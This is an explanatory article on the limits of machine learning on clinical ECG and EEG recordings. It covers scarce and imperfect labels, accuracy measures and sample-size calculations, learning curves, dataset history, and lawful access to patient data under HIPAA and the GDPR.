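# Scarce labels, paper records and privacy rules as limits on clinical AI trained on medical recordings

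## What clinical recordings are and why models need them labelled

A clinical recording is a stored body signal measured over time, such as the voltage a beating heart produces at the skin. Hospitals make recordings to diagnose and monitor patients, and engineers have written software to interpret them since the 1960s. Much of the recent software uses machine learning, in which a model learns rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These examples need labels, which are the diagnoses, events or measurements attached to a recording or part of it. Developers train a model on some labelled recordings and use others to measure how often it is right.

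### The signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the electrical signals that spread through the body as heart cells discharge and recharge with each beat. The standard hospital version has 12 leads, named I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF and V1 to V6. Each lead is a voltage trace that shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a Boston hospital collection in which each ECG lasts 10 seconds and the machine samples each lead 500 times a second (500 Hz). A computer handles each recording as a grid of 12 rows and 5,000 columns, or 60,000 voltages.

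Portable monitors record for much longer, often a full day, but with only one or two leads, and the missing angles matter for some diagnoses. Dave, Dave and Moussa (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, cite a study of patients with unstable coronary disease in which a single lead missed 42% of events.

The electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, usually through 19 electrodes in the standard 10–20 layout. The routine sessions in *Analysis of Clinical Characteristics, Background, and Paroxysmal Activity in EEG* lasted 20 minutes and were sampled at 200 Hz. Patients rested with their eyes closed and then open, breathed hard for three minutes, and sat in front of a lamp flashing 5 to 33 times a second. One session yields about 4.6 million voltage readings. Sampling rates differ between hospitals. A German university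 hospital used 256 Hz in *Normative characterization of age-related periodic and aperiodic activity*, and the critically ill patients in *Quantified EEG for the Characterization of Epileptic Seizures versus Periodic Activity* were recorded at 512 Hz. Anyone who pools such recordings has to convert them to a common rate first.

Bedside monitors in intensive care record waveforms continuously for hours or days, typically a few ECG leads along with breathing, blood pressure and the pulse. At 125 Hz, a common rate for these monitors, a single signal contains 10.8 million values a day. Gow and colleagues explain that these long recordings catch abnormal rhythms, but doctors still need a full 12-lead ECG to look for a heart attack or a poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

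### Learning from labelled examples

Most diagnostic models come from supervised learning, which means training on recordings together with their labels. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the voltages and gives out a probability *p* for each diagnosis. Training software compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 if the diagnosis is present and 0 if it is absent, and computes a penalty. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-II*, who trained a network on ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service, used the standard penalty for this kind of task, binary cross-entropy:

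penalty = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A recording might be labelled atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

The formula compares the model's answer with the label, not with the patient's actual heart rhythm. If a cardiologist overlooked the fibrillation and entered 0, a model that correctly answers 0.9 incurs the penalty of 2.30, and training pushes it towards the cardiologist's mistake. A few such errors may have little effect among thousands of good labels, but errors that follow a pattern tend to do more harm because the model can learn the pattern.

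Developers divide their labelled recordings into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the validation set to choose between versions of the model and fix the threshold (the probability above which it reports a diagnosis), and the test set only to measure the finished model. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, divide their 21,799 German ECGs into ten parts and recommend parts 1 to 8 for training, part 9 for validation and part 10 for testing. All of a patient's recordings are in the same part, because otherwise a model could score well on the test by picking up traits of patients it was trained on. Every recording in parts 9 and 10 has been read by at least one person, unlike some in the other parts, so the labels used for validation and testing are more trustworthy.

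External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital or region that played no part in building it. It is unrelated to the validation set, though the shared word often causes confusion.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the model's answers with a reference standard, the labels they treat as correct. Suppose a model screens 1,000 ECGs for atrial fibrillation, and the reference standard puts 20 of them in that category. The counts might come out like this:

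| | Fibrillation in the reference standard | No fibrillation in the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports fibrillation** | 18 | 49 |
| **Model reports none** | 2 | 931 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27%.

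A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity can still be wrong in nearly three alarms out of four. This happens when fibrillation is rare among the people tested, because the 5% of healthy people wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of sick people correctly flagged. If half of the people tested had fibrillation, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 95%. Predictive value therefore depends on the population as well as the model, and a value measured in one population does not apply to a clinic where the condition is more or less common.

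Published models show the same gap. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Schots, Pizarro and colleagues, 2025) describes a European test of a model for detecting a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. When the model found no weakness, it was right 96% of the time, but only 39.9% of its alarms were correct. US regulators cleared an automatic fibrillation detector on the basis of 98% sensitivity, but Dave and colleagues report that in everyday use its positive predictive value was as low as 5% (19 false alarms for each true one) before a clinician had checked the alerts.

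Changing the threshold improves one measure and worsens another. Abreu and colleagues applied two rules for setting thresholds to the same network. The first gave a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 63% across all diagnoses, while the second gave 95% and 23%. A sensitivity figure therefore means very little on its own. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case than to a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is, which makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to the number of false alarms.

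### What a label is attached to

The most detailed labels mark single heartbeats. The *Long Term AF Database* (2008) holds 84 ECG recordings, most of them 24 to 25 hours long, with over 9 million labels for beats and rhythms. A segment label marks where something starts and stops, such as a run of abnormal rhythm or a seizure. In the study of critically ill patients mentioned above, the researchers identified the start and end of each episode in the EEG by eye.

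Labelling a whole recording takes much less work than labelling each beat, and most large ECG collections have only whole-recording labels. In PTB-XL, each ten-second ECG carries one or more of 71 standard statements. A statement such as "premature beat" does not identify which of the ten or so beats was premature, so the model needs more examples to learn to locate it.

Other labels come from outside the recording. EchoNext, a dataset hosted by the online archive PhysioNet, pairs 100,000 ECGs with findings of structural heart disease from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. A label can also be something that happened to the patient later. For *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality*, researchers linked some 2.5 million Brazilian ECGs to the national register of deaths, matching records by the probability that they belonged to the same person. With labels like these,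 a model can learn things that no cardiologist reads off the trace. Schots and colleagues describe one that picked out patients with intermittent atrial fibrillation from ECGs taken while the rhythm was normal, with an AUROC of 0.87. But linking records can also introduce errors, since a wrong match in the register puts the wrong label on a good ECG.

Even a label that a cardiologist assigns by looking at the trace can mean different things. Abreu and colleagues point out that some ECG diagnoses are simply measurements, such as a long interval between two waves. Others are diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from the ECG, such as atrial fibrillation. A heart attack needs confirmation by other means. According to Schots and colleagues, 25 to 30% of patients with a blocked coronary artery lack the classic sign on the ECG. A model trained to find that sign could match its labels perfectly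 and still miss those patients.

### From 48 recordings to ten million

The best-known labelled ECGs date from the 1970s. In 1975, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began working together on abnormal heart rhythms. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes how the team drew 48 half-hour excerpts from about 4,000 day-long recordings, choosing 23 at random and 25 because they contained uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias. Two cardiologists independently reviewed each excerpt and settled their disagreements by consensus. This produced about 109,000 labelled beats, roughly one for every 0.8 seconds of signal.

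The team released the database in 1980. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, calls it the first open-access health database and says the team sent it to about 100 sites on magnetic tape, then from 1989 on CD-ROM, posting about 400 CD-ROM copies by the end of the 1990s. In 1999 the US National Institutes of Health funded PhysioNet to share such data online. By June 2025 PhysioNet held more than 15 terabytes in 215 databases, plus over 150 other databases that require credentials. Most of its datasets were added after 2020, according to MIT's *physionet at 25*.

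The MIT-BIH labels were made carefully but are not perfect. As late as 2018, the database's maintainers moved one beat label by 34 samples, about a tenth of a second. The choice of patients is a bigger limitation. The team selected more than half of the excerpts for their unusual rhythms, so Moody and Mark warn against using the pooled results to estimate how common arrhythmias are. For the same reason, a positive predictive value computed on these excerpts would not hold in an ordinary clinic. The database also covers only 47 people. Even so, *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification* found that most studies in the field test their methods on the same three databases, including MIT-BIH.

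Later collections are far larger, and their labels come from less painstaking work.

| Database | Released | ECGs | People | Who or what supplied the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 1980 | 48 (30 minutes each) | 47 | Two cardiologists, beat by beat | Moody and Mark |
| PTB-XL | 2020 | 21,799 | 18,869 | Up to two cardiologists; software for some | Wagner and colleagues |
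| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 2023 | about 800,000 | nearly 160,000 | ECG machines; cardiologists too for just over 600,000 | Gow and colleagues |
| Harvard-Emory | 2023 | over 10 million | about 2 million | Mostly software | Clifford |
| CODE-II | 2026 | 2,735,269 | 2,093,807 | A cardiologist for each ECG | Abreu and colleagues |

Counting recordings somewhat exaggerates the growth, since the newer ECGs last only about ten seconds. Even so, the MIT-BIH database contains 24 hours of signal and the Harvard-Emory database about 28,000, which is far too much to label by the old method. A cardiologist spending one minute on each of 10 million ECGs would need more than 80 years of full-time work, without labelling individual beats. Clifford considers expert labelling on this scale impractical and too expensive, and warns that the substitutes, a single expert or an algorithm, are likely to pass their own biases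 on to the model. An ECG machine's automatic reading is a weak label, meaning one taken from a source made for another purpose. A newer description of the Harvard-Emory database by Koscova and colleagues also lists physicians' reviews of the software's readings, which is a small improvement.

CODE-II is a partial exception to Clifford's rule. Its cardiologists read 2.7 million ECGs as part of their existing job at a telehealth service, which employs more than 40 cardiologists and issues over 8,000 ECG reports a day. But each label usually comes from only one reader, and only a 15,000-patient portion of the main collection is openly available.

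Abreu and colleagues argue that good labels and a clinically sensible list of diagnoses may matter more than the number of recordings. Their network, first trained on CODE-II, adapted to German and Chinese ECGs better than rival models, including one first trained on 9.1 million recordings. This is suggestive, but the rivals also differed in design and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of careful labels. They add that training on an earlier Brazilian collection, labelled for only six diagnoses, brought limited gains, which seems to reflect the narrow range of diagnoses rather than how carefully each recording was labelled.

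A large collection of recordings is not necessarily varied. Clifford notes that the available ECGs come mainly from a few datasets in the United States, with one or two from Europe and China, one from Brazil and none from Africa.

### Three obstacles, in training and in testing

Training a model on recordings outside these collections is difficult for three reasons. Few recordings have systematic labels. Many survive only on paper or as PDF files, so someone must first convert the image of the trace back into voltages. Confidentiality rules limit who may use the rest.

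These problems affect testing as well as training, so a better training method would not be enough to get around them. In the example of 1,000 ECGs above, the cardiologist who made the reference standard might have missed five of the 20 true cases of fibrillation. If the model had caught all five, they would be counted as false alarms. Its measured sensitivity would fall from 90% to 87% and its positive predictive value from 27% to 19%, with no change in the model. Label errors can also inflate a model's score. A model that has learned to reproduce a particular ECG machine's labelling patterns will score well against that machine's labels, including the wrong ones.

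Storage formats and privacy rules mostly determine which patients a test of a model can include. If researchers can use only digital files, their results do not cover clinics that still print ECGs. If a second hospital cannot share its recordings, the model may have no external validation, so its accuracy outside the place where it was built remains unknown.

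## Working out how many labelled recordings are needed

Before labelling begins, developers can use a short formula to calculate how many labelled recordings they need to test a model. There is no equally simple formula for the number needed to train a neural network, so developers usually train on increasing amounts of data and see where accuracy levels off.

### Why a test depends on its positives

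Only recordings of true cases, called positives, count towards a model's measured sensitivity, so extra recordings from healthy people don't make the measurement more precise. With few positives, the measured sensitivity can differ greatly from the true value by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

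To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within *d* on either side, a test needs this many positives:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The figure 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. *p* has to be a guess, usually from a pilot or an earlier publication. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 positive recordings after rounding up.

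Dividing the number of positives needed by the prevalence gives the number of recordings needed. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) reports 8 cases of this dangerous, prolonged seizure activity among 604 hospital EEGs, a prevalence of 1.3%. At that rate, 139 positives require about 10,500 recordings, and experts would have to read them all. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in a form that includes prevalence. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide, equivalent to a margin of 5 points either side, as used here.

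| Margin either side of 90% | Positives needed | Recordings at 1.3% prevalence | Recordings if the margin must hold in a subgroup with a tenth of the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| 5 points | 139 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 3 points | 385 | 29,100 | 291,000 |
| 2 points | 865 | 65,300 | 653,000 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of recordings to label. The recording counts are also rough, because the prevalence estimate is based on only eight cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%, so the true requirement could be anywhere from 5,400 to 20,700 recordings, against the estimate of 10,500. A sensible plan is to keep labelling until enough positives have been found, instead of stopping at a fixed number of recordings.

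Large studies run into the same limit. ARISE, a trial that Schots and colleagues review, tested a model that alerts doctors to STEMI, a type of heart attack named after the change it causes in the ECG. Of the trial's 43,234 patients, 145 had a STEMI, barely enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points.

The formula assumes that the positives are independent, which in practice means one per patient. Intensive-care data often break this assumption. *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* (Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues, 2026) started from 25,714 ten-second segments from only 349 patients. A model that misreads one segment from a patient will probably misread the next. If each patient contributes *m* positives and the model's errors on them have correlation *r*, the effective number of positives is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five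 positives per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 140 positives are equivalent to about 47 independent ones.

### Small counts and subgroups

The model in the status epilepticus study found 7 of the 8 positives, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The simple interval behind the formula above would run from 65% to 110%, which is impossible. Whittle and colleagues warn that this method is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

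[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The model detected 7 of the 8 positive cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 53% to 98%, so it might miss almost half of all cases or almost none. The same recordings included 596 negatives, on which the model's specificity was 93.9%, with an interval of about 92% to 96%. An archive with few positive cases can therefore give a precise estimate of specificity but a very uncertain estimate of sensitivity.

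Measuring sensitivity within subgroups takes many more recordings. If older women, for example, make up a tenth of patients and have the same prevalence as everyone else, a test set of 10,500 recordings contains about 14 positives from this group. A model that found 13 of them would have a sensitivity of 93%, with an interval of 69% to 99%. Getting 139 positives from the group takes about 105,000 recordings if patients are sampled at random. Sampling older women separately takes 10,500 recordings, which is much less work when the archive can be searched by age and sex.

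A training set can meet the recommended overall size and still include few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025) gives the example of a model for acute kidney injury. A standard calculation recommends at least 511 people for this model, but a random sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. The second part of that work notes that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends checking how a model performs in subgroups, and argues for planning these checks when choosing the sample size.

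### Enriching a test set with rare cases

Researchers can label fewer recordings by enriching the test set, which means deliberately including a higher proportion of positives than a random sample would contain. They could then measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points and a specificity of 93.9% to within 2 points with 690 recordings (139 positives and 551 negatives) instead of 10,500.

Measured sensitivity and specificity will hold in the clinic only if the sampled positives and negatives resemble the ones seen there. Researchers usually find positives by searching hospital reports or diagnosis codes, so they won't find cases that the original doctors missed. If those cases are also hard for the model, its measured sensitivity will be too high. Similarly, filling the negatives with clean, normal recordings makes specificity look better than it would be on a ward.

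Enrichment may also fall short for the rarest conditions. Abreu and colleagues took care to include rare diagnoses in their test set of 8,475 ECGs, but only 0.4% of it, about 34 ECGs, shows STEMI. That is enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. For three rare diagnoses, out of 66 diagnoses in all, the model missed every case in the test set when it used the thresholds that had worked best on the validation set.

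Predictive values do not carry over from an enriched set at all, because they depend on prevalence. Researchers have to recalculate them from the sensitivity, the specificity and the true prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The status epilepticus model had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 93.9%. In the enriched set of 690 recordings, a fifth of which are positive, its positive predictive value would be 78%. At the true prevalence of 1.3%, it is 16%, or about five false alarms for each correct one, while the negative predictive value rises from 97% to 99.8%. Raising the specificity to 99% would increase the positive predictive value at the true prevalence to 54%, so an enriched set still needs many negatives.

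Galanty and colleagues sampled 600 segments for expert labelling so that the 16 heart rhythms in the nurses' charts kept their usual proportions, rather than enriching the sample for rare rhythms. Predictive values from such a sample need little correction for that hospital, but the sample contains few examples of rare rhythms.

### Guidance for validation studies

For years, researchers planned external validations using a rule of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew repeated samples from a large dataset to see how stable the results of six published models were, and recommended at least 100 events (patients with the outcome) and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept this only as a starting point, because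 the number needed also depends on the model and the patients.

Their main worry is calibration, or whether a model's probabilities match what happens. Of the patients given a 20% probability of a condition, about 20% should have it. A model can rank patients well, with a high AUROC, and still give probabilities that are all too high. Two measures of calibration are the ratio of observed to expected cases and the calibration slope, both ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

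Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. The model was perfectly calibrated by design, but among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. Researchers relying on a study this small could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one.

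To avoid this, they calculate a sample size for each measure and take the largest. For the covid-19 model, with an expected AUROC of 0.77 and an outcome in 43% of patients, the results were:

- 347 patients for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide
- 423 patients for a ratio of observed to expected cases with an interval 0.22 wide
- 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, for a calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide

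The study therefore needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of the records are likely to be unusable. Narrowing the calibration slope's interval to 0.2 would raise the number to 2,137 for only a small gain in certainty about the probabilities. Whittle and colleagues also calculated the sample sizes needed to estimate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values for the same model. None exceeded 949 patients at a 5-point margin, and the researchers expect the calibration slope to determine the sample size in most studies. But their examples have fairly common outcomes. For a condition as rare as status epilepticus, estimating sensitivity alone requires 10,500 recordings.

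A free program, pmvalsampsize, does these calculations in R, Stata and Python. It needs the expected prevalence, the expected AUROC and the likely spread of the model's probabilities. Researchers can also work out how wide the intervals will be for an archive of fixed size before they spend months applying for access. If they enrich the test set, they must correct the calibration too, for instance by weighting. In the set of 690, each negative would count about 19 times.

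### Learning curves for training

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy on a fixed test set changes as its training set grows. Abreu and colleagues trained the same network on data from between 1,000 and 1,050,000 Brazilian patients. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and more slowly after that.

Where the curve seems to flatten depends on the measure. Trained from scratch on 15,000 patients, the network had an average AUROC of 0.951 across the 66 diagnoses, and the figure was only slightly higher, at 0.978, with the full collection of about 2.1 million. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, rose more, from 0.410 to 0.561. When a diagnosis is rare, false alarms lower this measure much more than they lower AUROC. Having few positive examples can limit training as well as testing. This is a likely reason for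 the gain, since 15,000 patients include only about 15 examples of a diagnosis that affects one person in a thousand.

Many learning curves follow a power law, in which the error falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a floor. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, fitted one to a network called S4, trained from scratch to detect structural heart disease in the EchoNext ECGs:

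1 − AUROC = 0.677 × *N*^(−0.206) + 0.089

Here *N* is the number of training recordings. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.75 for 1,000 recordings, 0.81 for 10,000 and 0.84 for 50,000. The last term implies a maximum AUROC of 0.91, however many recordings are used. Halving the gap to that maximum takes about 29 times as many recordings.

The ceiling itself is not very reliable. Al-Masud and colleagues fitted curves to two other networks trained from scratch on the same task. At 1,000 and at 10,000 recordings, all three curves agree to within about 0.01. Yet their ceilings are 0.88, 0.91 and 1.00, and the last would mean perfect detection of heart disease from an ECG. A fitted curve can help predict performance with two or four times as much data, but not the limit of what a model can learn.

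For EEG, the number of people usually matters more than the number of recordings. Developers cut each EEG into short segments, so a few patients can yield thousands of training examples. Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, explain why the extra segments may not help. With *n* people and *m* segments from each, the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* + 1/√(*mn*). More segments per person reduce only the second term. If people's EEGs differ a lot, the first term dominates, and only more people will help.

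Their experiments mostly support this. Accuracy in telling normal from abnormal EEGs and in diagnosing dementia rose strongly as the number of people increased to several hundred, while extra segments from the same people added little. Beyond that, doubling the total by recruiting another 1,600 people would improve accuracy by only about 1%. For sleep staging, however, 25 people with many segments each were as good as 400 people with five each. Few EEG studies had included enough people to reach even the range where accuracy rises steeply. Half of the datasets in a 2019 review that they cite had fewer than 13 people.

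Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, tested five networks and found a similar range. For detecting abnormal EEGs, 930 to 967 people were enough for 90–92% of the maximum improvement, with only one to four minutes of EEG from each. They partly disagree with Bomatter and Gouk. When they kept the total amount of data fixed, it usually made little difference whether the data came from many people or few, though they checked this with only one of the five networks.

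These figures apply to particular tasks and networks. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) found no clear trend across ECG models, because the benefit of more data varied with the network's design and the training method. Pretraining can also reduce the number of labels needed. It is therefore better for developers to measure a learning curve on their own task than to rely on a published one. Mauricio and colleagues fitted their curves to results from 10%, 25% and 50% of the people and predicted the results for 75% and 100% fairly accurately in most cases. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that even the curve's slope at 50 labelled chest X-rays predicted well which tasks would reach high accuracy, but that study used pretrained models and images, so its finding may not hold for signals.

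*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding method that works with any type of model. Researchers start from a pilot or synthetic dataset and an assumed true model, simulate thousands of training sets of a given size, and train a model on each. They can then choose a size that gives, say, a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The worked examples use logistic regression and random forests, which train quickly. Training a deep network on raw ECGs thousands of times would take far more computation, so a learning curve from a labelled pilot is more practical for these models.

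## Getting lawful access to patient recordings

Hospitals hold most clinical recordings, and privacy law generally treats a recording linked to a patient as confidential, so developers need a lawful way to use these recordings. Developers can work inside the hospital, get consent from patients or a waiver from an ethics committee, use recordings that a hospital has de-identified, apply for credentialed access to a shared database, or analyse data in a secure computing environment that someone else controls. These routes differ in how many patients they cover and in what data developers can copy and combine.

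### From the hospital archive to the secure environment

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule lets a hospital use patient records to assess and improve its own care. It also lets researchers look through records to plan a study, as long as they take no identifiable information away, so a team can count the positive cases in an archive before choosing a sample size. But building a model for other hospitals to use is research, which needs further permission. One hospital's archive also can't provide external validation.

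Asking each patient for permission works for a new study with a few hundred participants. It is hardly feasible for the 10,500 EEGs in the status epilepticus example, because many of the patients will have moved or died. The Privacy Rule therefore lets an ethics committee or a privacy board waive permission if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research needs both the waiver and identifiable information to be practicable. The researchers also need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible.

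Requiring consent can also change who is in the data. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies covering about 160,000 patients. Roughly two-thirds agreed to the use of their records. Those who agreed differed from those who did not, but not in a consistent direction, so developers have no standard correction to apply.

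De-identified recordings are much easier to share. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, describe open databases that researchers can download directly, often under a licence that allows any use. The people who share the data are relied on to remove the identifiers first, and no one can do much to trace misuse afterwards.

Controlled-access databases, such as PhysioNet's credentialed ones, require researchers to apply and usually to sign a data use agreement, which sets what they may do with the data. Some databases charge a fee. Hallaj and colleagues note that this vetting reduces the risk of misuse but can exclude people who don't belong to a trusted institution. Access can also end if the committee that reviews applications stops working.

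In a secure research environment, or enclave, researchers analyse the data where they are stored and cannot take them out. The US *All of Us* research programme works this way. Training a deep network requires an environment with enough computing power, and the operator has to decide whether researchers may take the trained model out. Two hospitals with separate environments can't pool their recordings, but they may be able to train one model jointly by exchanging model updates (federated learning).

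### What HIPAA removes from a recording

The Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains the two de-identification methods that the rule accepts.

The Safe Harbor method requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to patients, their relatives, employers and household members:

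- names, and places smaller than a state
- all parts of dates except the year
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, including serial numbers
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

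Under the alternative, expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the reasons. HIPAA also allows a limited data set for research. This keeps more detail but is still protected health information, so the recipient must sign a data use agreement.

The methods have different effects on an ECG taken from a 93-year-old on 14 March 2019:

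| Field in the file | Safe Harbor | Expert determination | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of recording | 2019 | As precise as the expert considers safe | 14 March 2019 |
| Age | 90 or older | As precise as the expert considers safe | 93 |
| ECG machine's serial number | Removed | Depends on the expert's assessment | Removed |
| ZIP code | First three digits, if the area has more than 20,000 people | Depends on the expert's assessment | Kept |

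Safe Harbor leaves the voltages unchanged, so losing the date matters little for a model that only identifies the rhythm in a ten-second trace. It matters much more when the label comes from another record. To pair an ECG with an ultrasound scan of the heart, a developer needs to know that the two tests took place close together. To train a model to predict death within a year, the developer needs the dates of both the ECG and the death. The hospital has to link such records before it removes the dates. Under Safe Harbor, developers also can't put a patient's recordings from the same year in order.

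To protect privacy, the Boston hospital database MIMIC shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random offset. This preserves the intervals between that patient's tests, but dates for different patients are no longer comparable, so a developer cannot use them to train on one month's patients and test on the next month's.

Grouping everyone aged 90 or over has a smaller effect, but it prevents a developer from checking whether a model works as well at 98 as at 90. The year of birth can also reveal a patient's age, so HHS says that for a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, the hospital should report the birth year as "on or before 1920".

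Without serial numbers, a developer may not be able to tell that one faulty machine produced a cluster of strange recordings. Many machines share the same manufacturer and model name, so these details can normally stay in the file. They are useful because filters and automatic readings differ between models.

Free text is harder to de-identify. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. An EEG may come with comments that a technician typed during the session, and the hospital must remove any recognisable identifier from them, except doctors' names.

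Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A recording from a rare event that made the news could fail this test. Knowing about re-identification research does not by itself violate the condition, so a hospital may still release ECGs even though Hallaj and colleagues report that researchers have matched ECGs to individuals with accuracies of 75% to 100%.

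Expert determination can preserve more detail, but its results are less predictable. HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk and requires no particular qualification for the expert. The expert considers what the expected recipient could do with the data, so a dataset that is safe to share with one university might not be safe to post online. Some experts limit their certificates to a fixed period because computing power and the other data available to a recipient change.

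Under either method, the hospital can keep a code that links each recording to its patient, so that someone can check the chart when a developer finds a suspicious label. The code must not be derived from information about the patient. Running the medical record number through a standard scrambling function without a secret key is inadequate, because a recipient could run possible record numbers through the same function and look for a match.

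### Health data under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives health data extra protection. Under Article 9, an organisation may use them only if one of a list of exceptions applies. The most relevant exceptions for developers are explicit consent and scientific research with suitable safeguards. The research exception depends on EU or national law, so a study that is lawful without consent in one member state may need consent in another. An organisation also needs one of the legal grounds required for using any personal data, such as a task in the public interest.

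The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers. It distinguishes pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity and someone keeps the key separately, from anonymous data. Data are anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, if nobody can identify the patient by any means reasonably likely to be used. A set of ECGs that satisfies Safe Harbor could still be personal data in Europe, for instance if the hospital holds the key.

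The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, rejecting an assumption many lawyers had made for years. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank, and passed some of them, in coded form, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

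*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every person, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on the original holder's position when it collects the data, so it applied to the SRB whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone. The court sent the case back to the lower court for a final decision.

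The court decided the case under the data protection law for EU institutions. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, that law and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling is also a guide to the GDPR.

If a hospital sends coded ECGs to a software company and keeps the key, the recordings are still personal data for the hospital, which must tell patients that the company will receive them. They are also personal data for the company if it has realistic means of identifying the patients. A start-up with no other health data may have none. A company that has also sold heart-monitoring watches to some of the same patients, and stores their ECGs under their names, might be able to match the two sets of recordings. The ruling therefore helps some developers, but each one has to assess its own position,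 and a company that passes the recordings on needs to consider whether the next recipient could identify the patients.

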